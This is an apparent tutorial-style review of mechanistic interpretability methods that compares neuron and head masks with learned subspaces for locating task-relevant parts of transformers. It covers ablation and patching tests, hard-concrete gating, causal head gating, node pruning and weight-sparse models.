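# Masks and subspaces: two ways to locate the task-relevant parts of a neural network

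## What a mask selects, what a subspace selects, and how each is tested

A neural network turns an input into an output through intermediate numbers called activations. Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how these activations produce the network's behaviour. One of its basic tasks is localisation, which means finding the part of the activations that a network depends on to do something specific, such as finish a sentence with the right name or judge whether an argument is valid.

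To locate the part of a network that carries a task, node masks keep or remove whole units, while subspace methods keep, remove or exchange a few directions in a vector of activations. Each direction usually mixes many units. Both methods test a selection by altering the activity while the network runs and measuring the change in its output. They can still give very different sizes for the part that carries the task, partly because they can select different things.

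### The parts of a transformer

The networks in question are mostly transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through its layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token, and each block of the network then adds to it:

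stream after the block = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, therefore, the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier components wrote.

An attention head carries information between tokens by reading the streams of some tokens and adding a result to the stream of another. The heads in a layer work independently and in parallel, each in its own small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

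The MLP (multilayer perceptron), the other half of a block, works on one token at a time. It computes g(xW₁)W₂, in slightly simplified notation from *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). The first matrix, W₁, maps the stream x to a longer vector, typically four times as long. The function g acts on each entry separately; a common simple choice, the ReLU, sets negative entries to zero. The second matrix, W₂, maps the result back to the size of the stream. The entries of g's output are the MLP's neurons.

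Papers differ in what they call a neuron. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses the word for any single dimension of any hidden vector. It helps to call the entries of the residual stream channels instead, because only the MLP's inner entries pass through a nonlinear function one at a time.

### Selecting nodes, selecting directions

A node is a unit that a researcher can switch off individually. Researchers decide what counts as a node before the search begins. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), they commonly use attention heads and MLP blocks, and some recent work uses single neurons. A node can also be specific to one token position (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023). A node mask assigns 1 to each node to keep and 0 to each node to remove.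 Methods that learn the mask by gradient descent allow values in between during training and push them towards 0 or 1.

A circuit is a set of nodes, or of connections between nodes, that suffices for a task under a stated test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats "circuit" as an operational term because the circuit found depends on the choice of nodes, the search procedure and the measure of success.

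A subspace method works at a site, meaning a layer and a set of token positions. The activation there is a vector h with d entries. All the linear combinations of k independent directions in this d-dimensional space form a subspace of rank k. Directions are orthonormal if they have length one and are at right angles to each other. If the columns of a d × k matrix U are orthonormal directions that span the subspace, the matrix P = UUᵀ maps any vector to the part of it inside the subspace, and I − P, where I is the identity matrix, gives the part outside.

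A mask over the neurons of one site can be written in the same notation. Its P is a diagonal matrix with a 1 on the diagonal for each neuron the mask keeps and 0 everywhere else.

### Retention, ablation and interchange

Retention keeps the selected part and replaces everything else. Let μ be the mean activation at the site. The operation is

h → μ + P(h − μ)

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, use this formula to search for a minimal viable subspace (MVS), the lowest-rank subspace that preserves a task. They take μ from neutral text that shares nothing with the tasks they evaluate. Subtracting the mean and adding it back sets the discarded directions to their average value, so the rest of the network still receives input of roughly the usual size.

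Ablation is the complementary operation. It replaces the selected part and keeps the rest:

h → μ + (I − P)(h − μ)

Retention tests sufficiency, or whether the network can still do the task with only the selected part, and ablation tests necessity. A part can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose two heads each write the correct answer into the stream, and a later layer needs only one copy. Each head is sufficient because retaining it preserves the task, but neither is necessary because removing just one does no harm. This kind of redundancy is common enough that Bayat Makou and colleagues give it as one reason searches on the same task return different circuits. They also cite evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of both properties.

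The reference value, which replaces the removed activity, is commonly the mean, zero, or the activation that the network produces on a counterfactual input, a minimally changed prompt with a different correct answer. The formula stays the same, with the chosen value in place of μ.

Conmy and colleagues prefer the counterfactual value, following an argument that zeros and means push a network into states it would never reach by itself. But on two small transformers compiled from known algorithms, their search procedure recovered the circuits poorly with counterfactual values and perfectly with zeros. Part of the difficulty is that the choice of counterfactual input also determines what the test measures. Mueller and colleagues give the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". If the counterfactual prompt replaces a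 name with a random one, the test measures whether the model ranks the right name above a random one, not whether it produces the right name.

Interchange, also called activation patching, copies activity from one run into another. With a base input and a source input, it does this:

h(base) → (I − P)h(base) + P h(source)

An interchange is algebraically an ablation whose reference value comes from the source run. An ablation succeeds if performance falls, whereas an interchange succeeds if the output changes to the specific new answer that would be correct if the selected part held the information in question. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses this criterion to learn a subspace. When P = I, the interchange replaces the whole activation at the site, so there is no subspace to learn. This is called whole-state patching.

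### Scoring the result

Accuracy is the plainest score, and a coarse one. Many studies look further into the output, which for a language model is a probability for every possible next token. KL divergence measures how far one such distribution q lies from another, p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

The sum runs over all tokens y, and the result is zero only when the distributions are identical. Suppose the intact model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the wrong answer 0.1, and that after an intervention these become 0.6 and 0.4. The top answer is the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but the KL divergence is about 0.23. Kean and Boix-Adsera train their subspaces to keep this divergence small between the intact model and the model under retention, and Conmy and colleagues use it to decide which connections can be removed from a circuit.

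Faithfulness is the general name for how closely the model reproduces its original task behaviour when only the selected part remains. Mueller and colleagues define it as a ratio:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the gap between the model's raw scores (logits) for the correct answer and for the counterfactual input's answer, and "empty" means the model with every component ablated. A ratio of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the gap, and 1 means it recovers all of it. The ratio can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that reduce m.

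Whether such a surplus is good depends on the goal. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used one word for two goals. Some want to find the components that help performance, while others want every component that affects the behaviour, including those that hurt it. KL divergence suits the second goal because it counts both mistakes and unusually confident correct answers as deviations from the original model.

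### Every neuron mask at a site is a subspace

Suppose a mask keeps the second and third of four neurons, and a subspace is spanned by the coordinate axes e₂ and e₃. The subspace's projection matrix UUᵀ has ones in the second and third places on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so it is identical to the mask. The informal note *What is DAS doing?* works through this case with numbers.

The same is true for numbers other than two and four. For any mask that keeps k neurons at a site, let the columns of U be the coordinate axes of those neurons. Then UUᵀ equals the mask's diagonal matrix, so the mask selects a rank-k subspace that lies along the axes. Most subspaces are tilted relative to the axes, so no mask can select them.

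A vector of 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million possible masks that keep exactly two entries. The rank-2 subspaces of the same vector space form a continuous family with 8,188 free parameters, and the masks are isolated points in that family.

An inequality follows. Fix the site, the rank, the reference value, the training prompts and the objective L to be minimised. Then

lowest L over all rank-k subspaces ≤ lowest L over all k-neuron masks

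because the left-hand side searches a set that contains everything on the right. The argument uses no property of L, so it holds for KL divergence, for accuracy under interchange and for anything else one might train on. It does require a finished mask. A half-trained mask with an entry of 0.5 shrinks a neuron instead of keeping or removing it, and no orthogonal projection does that.

A mask can also select whole attention heads. If we stack the outputs of a layer's heads into a single vector, before the matrix that writes them to the residual stream, then keeping one head keeps a block of 64 or 128 entries and adds that number to the rank.

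### Two neurons, one task variable

The inequality permits a tie. A small example shows how it can be strict. Let two neurons carry

h₁ = a + b  and  h₂ = a − b

where a is the quantity the task needs and b is a distractor, both with mean zero. The output adds the neurons together and so reads h₁ + h₂ = 2a. In the intact network b cancels.

A mask that keeps only one neuron breaks the cancellation, so the output becomes a + b or a − b. With a = 1 and b = 3, the activation is (4, −2) and the correct output is 2, but keeping only the first neuron gives 4 and keeping only the second gives −2, which has the wrong sign. If a and b are independent and b has more than three times the variance of a, keeping one neuron produces a larger mean squared error than keeping neither. The mask has to keep both neurons to get the output right, which means selecting the entire vector. This preserves the distractor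 along with the task variable, so any other component that reads h₁ − h₂ = 2b is unaffected.

The subspace method needs one direction, u = (1, 1)/√2. Projecting onto it turns (a + b, a − b) into (a, a), so the output is 2a for every value of b. Ablating the same direction leaves (b, −b), which sums to zero. Interchanging it with a source input whose values are a′ and b′ gives (a′ + b, a′ − b), so the output becomes 2a′ while b is unchanged. On this vector, a search over neurons therefore gives a size of two out of two, while a search over directions gives one.

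Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) give a closely related example in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, the paper that introduced DAS. They build a network that answers "true" only if both of its inputs are true. Its two hidden units hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees, and it makes no errors. Copying the first hidden unit's value from a run on (true, true) into a run on (false, true) should change the output to "true" if that unit holds the first input, but the output stays "false". Judged unit by unit, the network seems not to represent its two inputs separately. Undoing the rotation puts one input in each dimension, and every such exchange then gives the correct output. The researchers conclude that the earlier negative result was an artefact of the basis, the set of axes the experimenter chose.

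The example is built to favour subspaces. If the network had stored a in one neuron and b in the other, the best direction would have been a coordinate axis, and the mask would have found it. How often real networks resemble the example is an empirical question.

### What the inequality does not settle

The guarantee covers only the training objective. A flexible search can overfit its training prompts, so a subspace that beats every mask on those prompts may do worse than a mask on new ones. Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on random, untrained networks that performed at chance on a test of whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The search gained nothing in small networks, but once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, the learned subspace could steer the output better than chance. They treat this as evidence that DAS cannot build new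 behaviour out of random structure. That seems right for the small networks, but the results for the large ones show that the search can exploit random structure when the vector is wide enough.

The guarantee also applies only to the best possible subspace, which gradient descent may not find. A badly tuned search can produce a subspace that performs worse than a good mask. A simple precaution is to start the search from the axes that the best mask selected and keep the best subspace found, which ensures that the result is never worse than the mask on the training objective.

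A mask takes far fewer numbers to describe than a subspace of the same rank. Selecting two neurons out of 4,096 takes two index numbers, while a basis for a rank-2 subspace of the same space takes 8,192 real numbers. The mask is also easier to interpret. A reader can look up which texts activate neuron 1,207 and which weights feed it, but a direction with thousands of non-zero entries needs further analysis before a reader can interpret it.

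Many masks cover more than one site, and this is the most important point for comparing published results. A mask over all of a model's heads or neurons selects from dozens of layers together, so no single P at one layer corresponds to it. For such a mask, the inequality holds only if the subspace method also gets a projection at every layer, with rank equal to the number of vector entries the mask keeps at that layer, counting one for each neuron and 64 or 128 for each head. Without this matching, sizes such as "40 neurons across the model" and "two directions at layer 22" are not directly comparable.

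### Whether neurons are natural units

A mask over neurons makes sense only if neurons are better places to look than arbitrary directions. For the inner entries of an MLP, the function g gives a structural reason to think they are. For example, the ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we instead rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result depends on the axes along which the function acts, so an MLP's axes are part of its computation. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a privileged basis makes individual neurons more likely to be meaningful on their own. It doesn't guarantee that they are, because a neuron can still compute a + b.

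Residual-stream channels lack this support. Components read from the stream and write to it through linear maps, and Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole stream, and those maps to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So in theory, a mask over channels selects along arbitrary axes.

Trained models depart somewhat from the theory that the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. In large transformers, certain channels take values up to twenty times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, trained transformers with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. The models learned equally well and the extreme values disappeared from the stream, so transformers evidently do not need special axes there. The suspected cause of the extreme values, provisionally, is Adam, the standard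 training algorithm, which scales each weight's update separately and so treats the axes along which the weights are stored differently from other directions.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched single channels between pairs of models, using 12 language models, then repeated the matching after random rotations. The average correlation between matched channels was 0.27 along the original axes and 0.25 after rotation, a small gap that appeared for every pair of models. The best rotation they found gave far higher correlations than either. In a separate set of models, the gap was close to zero before training and grew during training. These results fit poorly with *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a mathematical account that derives privileged axes for the MLP and attention branches of a transformer but none for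 the residual stream. But the measured preference for the original axes is too weak to change the practical advice much. A channel is slightly better than a random direction and much worse than a well-chosen one, so a mask over channels starts at a disadvantage that a mask over MLP neurons may not share.

### Who wrote to the subspace

Nodes have the further advantage of being places where computation happens, even when their axes are arbitrary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls neurons and heads architectural coordinates. If a mask keeps a head, the researcher also knows where to look next.

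A subspace of the residual stream carries no such label. The stream at a given layer is a sum, as *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) writes it out, of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. Projecting the stream onto a direction u projects every term:

uᵀ(stream) = uᵀ(embedding) + uᵀ(head 1) + uᵀ(head 2) + … + uᵀ(MLP 1) + …

A value of 2 along u could come from one head that wrote 2, or from a head that wrote 5 and an MLP that wrote −3. The second case is realistic because Elhage and colleagues report hints that some neurons and heads erase what others have written. Since the contributions add linearly, a researcher can compute each one separately and rank the components. This additional analysis finds only the components that wrote to the subspace directly, so it can miss a head three layers earlier that supplied their input but wrote nothing along u.

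## Masking heads and neurons in pretrained models

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. There are about 2 × 10⁴³ ways to keep some of these 144 heads and remove the rest, too many to try them all. Gradient descent makes the search feasible. The researcher lets each mask entry take any value between 0 and 1 and adjusts all of them together to reduce a loss, such as the KL divergence from the intact model, while the model's weights stay fixed. Keeping every head would make the KL divergence zero, so the loss also includes a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, that grows as the mask keeps more heads. After training, a threshold turns each entry into 0 or 1.

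If many entries settle at intermediate values such as 0.4, the network may behave differently once the threshold rounds them. The penalty is also hard to define. The number of non-zero entries, called the L₀ norm, changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. Penalizing the sum of the entries instead provides a gradient, but also pushes down entries that should stay at 1.

### The hard-concrete gate

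A common solution to both problems comes from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, who wanted to remove weights from networks to make them faster. They replace each mask entry with a random gate. The gate is often exactly 0 or exactly 1, but the odds change smoothly with a trainable number θ. To draw a value z for the gate, take a random u between 0 and 1 and compute

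s = σ( [log(u / (1 − u)) + θ] / β )

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a temperature. The smaller β is, the more often s is close to 0 or 1. The second line stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so the gate can be exactly 0 or 1. With β = 0.5 and θ = 0, the gate is exactly 0 in 23% of draws, exactly 1 in another 23%, and in between in the rest. If θ rises to 3, the gate is exactly 1 in 86% of draws and exactly 0 in fewer than 2%.

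The penalty is the probability that the gate is not zero, which has a simple formula:

P(z ≠ 0) = σ(θ + β log 11)

Summing this probability over all gates gives the expected number of open gates, a smooth substitute for the L₀ norm. An open gate adds the same penalty at 0.3 as at 1, so the penalty doesn't favour half-closed gates. Each training step draws a new set of gates, runs the network with them and passes the gradient back through the two formulas to θ. One gate can also multiply a whole group of numbers, so a single θ can switch a neuron or an attention head on or off.

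### Subnetwork probing

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) used these gates to study what a model already contains. The standard tool was a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property, such as each word's part of speech, from a model's activations. A strong probe may learn the property by itself, in which case its accuracy reveals little about the model. Subnetwork probing adds much less capacity to learn. It sets some of the model's weights to zero with hard-concrete gates, leaves the rest at their trained values, and trains the gates together with a final classification layer. The penalty weight stays at zero for the first quarter of training, rises linearly over the next half, then stays constant.

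The model was BERT, a text encoder from Google. With one gate per neuron, the masked network scored 93.4 on part-of-speech tagging, compared with 90.3 for a probe with one hidden layer. On parsing (recovering the grammatical links between words), the masked network scored 86.9 and the probe scored 76.7. On recognising names, they scored 87.9 and 84.8 respectively.

As a control, Cao and colleagues repeated the search on a BERT with random weights, where a good method should find nothing. They conclude that the mask is less able than the probe to learn a task by itself. The evidence for this is strong only on name recognition, where the mask scored 30.8 on the random model and the probe 53.3. The gap on parsing was three points, and on part-of-speech tagging the mask scored slightly higher than the probe. When they randomised the encoder but kept the trained word embeddings, the two methods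 differed by little more than one point on any task.

The evidence on simplicity is better. A mask needs one bit per gate, so keeping or removing each of BERT's 72 weight matrices takes 72 bits. Even this mask scored well on tagging and parsing, while the ordinary probe's performance dropped sharply at about 20,000 bits. The bit count omits the final classification layer, which both methods train.

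Later methods also use gates, but for different purposes. Subnetwork probing searches for a subnetwork that can do a labelling task the researcher supplies, while circuit studies usually look for the parts that produce a behaviour the model already has.

### Causal head gating

When a mask keeps a head, the task may need that head, or the head may do nothing and have been kept because removing it brought no gain. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) separates these cases by fitting the mask twice, once with a penalty that favors keeping heads and once with a penalty that favors removing them.

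Each attention head gets one gate G between 0 and 1. The gate multiplies the head's output just before the matrix that writes the layer's result to the residual stream, so the reference value is zero. The loss is

loss(G) = −Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ Σ logit(G)

where x is a prompt, y is the target text, and logit is the inverse of the sigmoid, clipped so that the first sum dominates. The first sum rewards gates that make the target text more probable. The second gives every gate a small push. When λ is positive the push is towards 1, and the result of the fit is G⁺. When λ is negative the push is towards 0, and the result is G⁻. Both fits start from the same gates, which the researchers train first with λ = 0. A gate that matters to the task should resist the push, and one that doesn't should follow it.

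| Role of the head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score | Predicted effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | G⁻ | performance falls |
| Interfering | low | low | 1 − G⁺ | performance rises |
| Irrelevant | high | low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) | no change |

The method needs only text for the model to predict, with no counterfactual inputs or fixed sentence templates. It can therefore handle tasks such as multi-step mathematics, where minimally changed prompts are hard to write. Because it trains one number per head, fitting the mask takes minutes even on models with billions of weights.

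Nam and colleagues fitted gates on four models of Meta's Llama 3 family, with 1 to 8 billion weights, using ten random seeds for each combination of model and task. On questions about syntax, 63% of heads had an irrelevance score of at least 0.5 and 26% had a facilitation score that high. The results for commonsense questions were similar, at 65% and 27%. The models needed far more of their heads for mathematics, where 53% were facilitating and 39% irrelevant. The researchers attribute this to the complexity of multi-step reasoning. The target texts may also explain part of the difference, because the gates have to preserve the English, arithmetic and typesetting code in a worked solution.

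To check the labels, the researchers ranked the heads by each score and gradually switched them off, starting from G⁺. The probability of the target text fell as they removed facilitating heads, barely changed as they removed irrelevant heads, and rose as they removed interfering heads, until no truly interfering heads were left. This confirms that the scores predict the effects of interventions, but the test setting was nearly the same as the one used to fit the gates.

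A comparison with causal mediation analysis is a more independent check. In that analysis, researchers patch one head at a time from a clean run into a corrupted one and measure how much of the correct behaviour returns. On two sets of tasks, the heads identified this way had clearly higher facilitation scores than other heads. To get this result, Nam and colleagues took each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits, because a single fit can miss an important head.

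Head classifications vary widely between fits. Across all models and tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering for at least one of the ten seeds. But on syntax, no model had more than 1.5% of heads that were facilitating for all ten. Mathematics was more stable, with 18% to 38% of heads facilitating for all ten, depending on the model.

Redundancy explains how this can happen. If either of two heads, A and B, is enough for the task, both gates stay open under the push towards 1. Under the push towards 0, one gate can close without hurting performance, but the other must then stay open. If B's gate closes, A is labelled facilitating and B irrelevant, and with another seed the labels may be swapped. "Irrelevant" therefore means that the other heads kept in that particular run are enough without this one. Likewise, a high G⁻ shows only that a head belongs to one sufficient set, and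 the intact model may not need it.

### Masks from whole blocks down to single neurons

Gating only the heads leaves out the MLPs, which hold most of a transformer block's weights. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) put hard-concrete gates on whole attention and MLP blocks, individual heads, MLP neurons, and the entries of each head's and each MLP's output, all at once. For GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, the gates add about 55,000 trainable parameters.

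The reference value comes from a counterfactual input. For the prompt "The war started in 1950 and ended in 19", for instance, the counterfactual has 1901 as the starting year. The network runs on both prompts in parallel, and each node's output becomes

m × (output in the main run) + (1 − m) × (output in the counterfactual run)

where m is the node's gate. The counterfactual run is never altered. The main run mixes the two at every node, so later layers receive the effects of all earlier replacements, as they would in the finished circuit. The loss adds the sparsity penalty to the KL divergence between the intact model's output and that of the mixed run.

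After training, a node stays if its gate is more likely to be open than shut. This rule is lenient, because a gate just over the threshold was exactly zero in almost half of its training draws and now opens fully. The leniency matters little if training has made nearly all gates either almost always open or almost always shut. A second rule removes everything inside a removed part, so removing an MLP block also removes all its neurons. Otherwise, the count of remaining neurons could include some with open gates that can't affect the output because their block is closed.

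The three tasks have standard test sets. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to produce the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. In Greater-Than, it is given the first year of a war and has to produce a later year as its end. In gendered pronouns, it has to produce "he" or "she" to match a first name. Haider and colleagues have published two versions of their results on GPT-2 small, and the circuits differ considerably between them.

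| Task | Version | Heads kept (of 144) | MLP blocks kept (of 12) | MLP neurons kept (of 36,864) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | earlier | 21 | 12 | 24,564 |
| IOI | revised | 34 | 6 | 9,735 |
| Gendered pronouns | earlier | 37 | 3 | 1,333 |
| Gendered pronouns | revised | 32 | 3 | 3,291 |
| Greater-Than | earlier | 28 | 5 | 4,570 |
| Greater-Than | revised | 9 | 6 | 3,366 |

(For IOI, the earlier version's summary gives 12,300 active MLP neurons, but its layer-by-layer counts show that this is the number removed.)

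The circuits did their tasks about as well as the whole model. In the earlier version, the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names on IOI was 3.18 in the whole model and 3.20 in the circuit. The gap between right and wrong pronouns went from 2.620 to 2.615. On Greater-Than, the probability of valid years minus that of invalid years rose from 0.37 to 0.39.

The circuits do less well on KL divergence, which was only 0.006 on Greater-Than but 0.49 on pronouns and 0.61 on IOI. For comparison, the divergence was 0.23 in the two-answer example, where the probability of the correct answer fell from 90% to 60%. The IOI circuit preserves the choice between the two names but much less of the model's full prediction. This is possible because the gap between the names can stay the same while the probabilities of all other words shift. The circuit has only 21 heads, but it also includes two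 thirds of the model's MLP neurons.

Haider and colleagues compare their circuits with those from two methods that remove connections between components but not individual neurons. On IOI, their earlier circuit had half as many heads as the one from Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over connections, but its KL divergence was 0.60, compared with 0.36 for Edge Pruning. On pronouns, edge attribution patching, which ranks connections by their gradients, kept 106 heads and reached a KL divergence of 0.15. The node masks gave both the fewest heads and the closest match only on Greater-Than. The head counts favour node masks to some extent, because methods that remove connections do not directly minimise the number of heads. The researchers say that the two approaches are not directly comparable.

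The clearest practical advantage of node pruning is that it uses less memory, and the earlier version claims a saving of 5 to 10 times. On GPT-2 small, node pruning used 6.3 gigabytes, compared with 33 for Edge Pruning and 73 for edge attribution patching, or about 5 and 12 times as much. Masking connections takes more memory because the outputs of earlier components have to be kept so that they can be recombined differently for each receiver, while a node mask changes each output once. The exact ratios are less certain because the paper states a batch size only for its own method.

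### Gaussian noise in place of a counterfactual

Writing counterfactual inputs takes work for every new task. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, avoid them during training by replacing removed activity with noise:

g × h + (1 − g) × ε

Here h is a head's output, g is its gate, and ε is random Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as that head's outputs in the current batch. The gate is an ordinary sigmoid, so it never reaches 0 or 1 exactly. The researchers rank the heads by g and keep as many as they want, rather than applying a fixed threshold. The loss combines the KL divergence from the intact model with a bound on how much information about the original activations gets through the noise.

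Bian and colleagues tested this design on the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 by putting hard-concrete gates into the same framework. The hard-concrete version gave more probability to valid years in circuits with fewer than about 45 heads, and the Gaussian version did better in larger circuits. (One sentence in the paper can be read the opposite way, but only this reading fits the surrounding argument.) They dismiss the result for small circuits because all the methods had a high KL divergence there, meaning that none of those circuits reproduced the model well.

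This point is reasonable if the goal is to reproduce the model, but researchers who want the smallest set of parts that does a task work at that end of the range, where hard-concrete gates did better. The test also covers only one task in one model. A second comparison replaced the information term with the penalty from subnetwork probing. The result was about equal below 20 heads and clearly worse above that, so part of the Gaussian version's advantage may come from its penalty.

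On IOI, the full method found better small circuits than either subnetwork probing or the search procedure of Conmy and colleagues, which removes connections one at a time. On Greater-Than, the Conmy procedure found better small circuits. Bian and colleagues suggest that this task is harder for their method because it has many correct answers.

### The size of a circuit depends on the penalty

All of these methods search all layers together and return named parts, which researchers can then study directly. In Llama-3.2-1B, Haider and colleagues' IOI mask kept 58 of 512 heads, mostly in the later layers. The researchers then examined where each remaining head attended and what it added to the output. Some heads attended to the correct name and raised its score, while others attended to the repeated name and lowered its score. Earlier work had found these roles by hand in GPT-2. As the researchers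 acknowledge, the mask doesn't show which of the 58 heads pass information to each other.

The number 58 is less reliable than the names, because in every method here a larger penalty weight gives a smaller circuit and, past some point, a worse one. To locate each task in BERT, Cao and colleagues tried weights of 1, 5, 25 and 125 and took the largest that kept accuracy within 10% of a fully retrained model. A stricter tolerance could have given a larger subnetwork. Bian and colleagues found the same trade-off on IOI, where a heavier penalty closed more gates and raised the KL divergence. For node pruning, Haider and colleagues report that the largest usable weight was about 0.975 on GPT-2 and 0.85 on Llama-3.2-1B, and that it varied little between tasks within a model.

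The two versions of their GPT-2 results suggest that a lot can depend on this choice. The earlier version set a separate weight for each kind of node, from 0.1 for MLP blocks to 5 for MLP neurons. The revised version puts the penalties on a common scale and uses a single weight. On IOI, both versions trained on 200 examples for 500 epochs, yet one circuit has all 12 MLP blocks and the other has 6. Other settings may have changed, but the penalty is the most likely cause. A curve of faithfulness against size, like the one Bian and colleagues plot, is therefore more informative than a single circuit size.

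Random seeds seem to matter less for node pruning than for causal head gating. Haider and colleagues repeated the IOI search on Llama-3.2-1B with five seeds and found very similar circuits. The difference may come from the tasks, since IOI uses a few sentence templates while the syntax and commonsense sets are varied. Matching the model's entire output distribution may also allow fewer alternative solutions than making one target text probable. Nobody has run both methods on the same task. The methods also use different reference values, which alone can change the circuit.

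### Asking for specificity

A mask trained only to preserve a task will include everything the task uses, including the heads that process ordinary English. Researchers can narrow the selection by adding terms to the loss. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) looked for heads and MLP neurons that a model needs for one fact in one question format, such as the official language of France in a multiple-choice question. Their loss has a term for necessity (removing the selected parts should destroy the answer), one for sufficiency (copying their activations into a run with the country hidden in the prompt should restore it), one for sparsity, and one for specificity, which penalises any effect on other facts in the same format or on the same fact in other formats.

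They use a straight-through estimator instead of hard-concrete gates. The estimator applies a hard threshold when the network runs and ignores the threshold when computing the gradient. Louizos and colleagues had rejected this technique because it biases the gradient, but it keeps the mask strictly binary whenever the model runs during training.

On OLMo-2-7B, an open model, removing the selected parts cut accuracy on the targeted combination of fact and format by 29% to 89%, and on other combinations by at most 8%. Elhelo and colleagues conclude that the model stores the same fact separately for different formats. They tested with new phrasings of the questions, which makes simple overfitting less likely. But the search covered many neurons and explicitly rewarded leaving other formats unaffected, so it might find parts that handle the format and the fact jointly even if the formats share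 much of the underlying knowledge.

Nam and colleagues used a similar idea for heads. A model that sees ten pairs of opposites and then a new word has to infer the task from the examples and produce the new word's opposite. An ordinary mask keeps the heads for both steps. Their contrastive version trains one mask to preserve performance on a set of tasks when the prompt gives an instruction and to destroy performance on the same tasks when the prompt gives only examples, or the reverse. They trained on five tasks and tested on a sixth.

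On forming plurals, a mask meant to preserve learning from examples lowered accuracy with examples from 98% to 92% and accuracy with instructions from 98% to zero. The opposite mask, meant to preserve performance with instructions, removed learning from examples completely but also lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. The masks preserved the intended ability well on three of the six tasks for instructions and on four for examples. In the other cases, the two abilities probably share heads.

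A gate on a whole head cannot separate functions that share it, because it scales them all by the same factor. Node pruning gates the individual entries of the head's output, and it removes about a third of the entries in the heads it keeps for IOI. These finer gates can also fail to separate functions, because the entries lie between two linear maps and their axes are in theory as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. Two functions that occupy different directions inside a head can therefore overlap on every entry.

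## Masking neurons in models trained to be sparse

Training causes different functions to overlap on the same entries, so researchers may be able to prevent the overlap by training a new model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using transformers in which nearly every weight is zero.

A neuron in a model trained to be sparse can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream. If the model spread a quantity over 50 channels, every neuron that used it would need 50 non-zero weights, and the model has too few for that. Training therefore tends to put each quantity in one or a few channels.

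The constraint also makes the axes of the residual stream less arbitrary than in ordinary transformers, because rotating the stream would make zero weights non-zero.

### Keeping most weights at zero

The models resemble GPT-2, usually with eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, and learn to predict Python code. In each training step, a variant of the Adam algorithm first updates all the weights. The procedure then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero, keeping the same fraction in every matrix. A weight at zero still receives gradients, so it can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. The fraction kept falls gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models about 1 weight in 1,000 remains. A milder rule keeps only the largest quarter of the activations at each point where the researchers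 later place a mask.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and use than dense models of similar ability, which is their main drawback. They do not expect sparse models to reach the level of the best current systems.

### Pruning to a target loss

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. In one task, a variable holds either a set or a string, and the model has to follow its name with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string. Each task has one mask, which applies to all its prompts and all token positions.

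The nodes are very small. They include single MLP neurons, separate nodes for reading from and writing to each residual channel, and single entries of an attention head's query, key and value vectors. A head computes a query at the token that receives information, and a key and a value at each token it might read from. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head copies.

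Each node has a trainable number τ. The mask keeps the node if τ is above 0 and otherwise fixes its activity at its mean over the pretraining data. The loss is

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

The search trains τ with a variant of the straight-through estimator that uses the slope of a sigmoid as the gradient. Gao and colleagues also tried pruning with hard-concrete gates, but could not get it to work as well as their own method.

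After training, they look for the smallest number of nodes with which the circuit reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token. They also rescale and shift the circuit's final logits to correct its confidence, but say they are unsure whether this is justified in general. Searching for good settings takes 256 pruning runs for each model-task pair.

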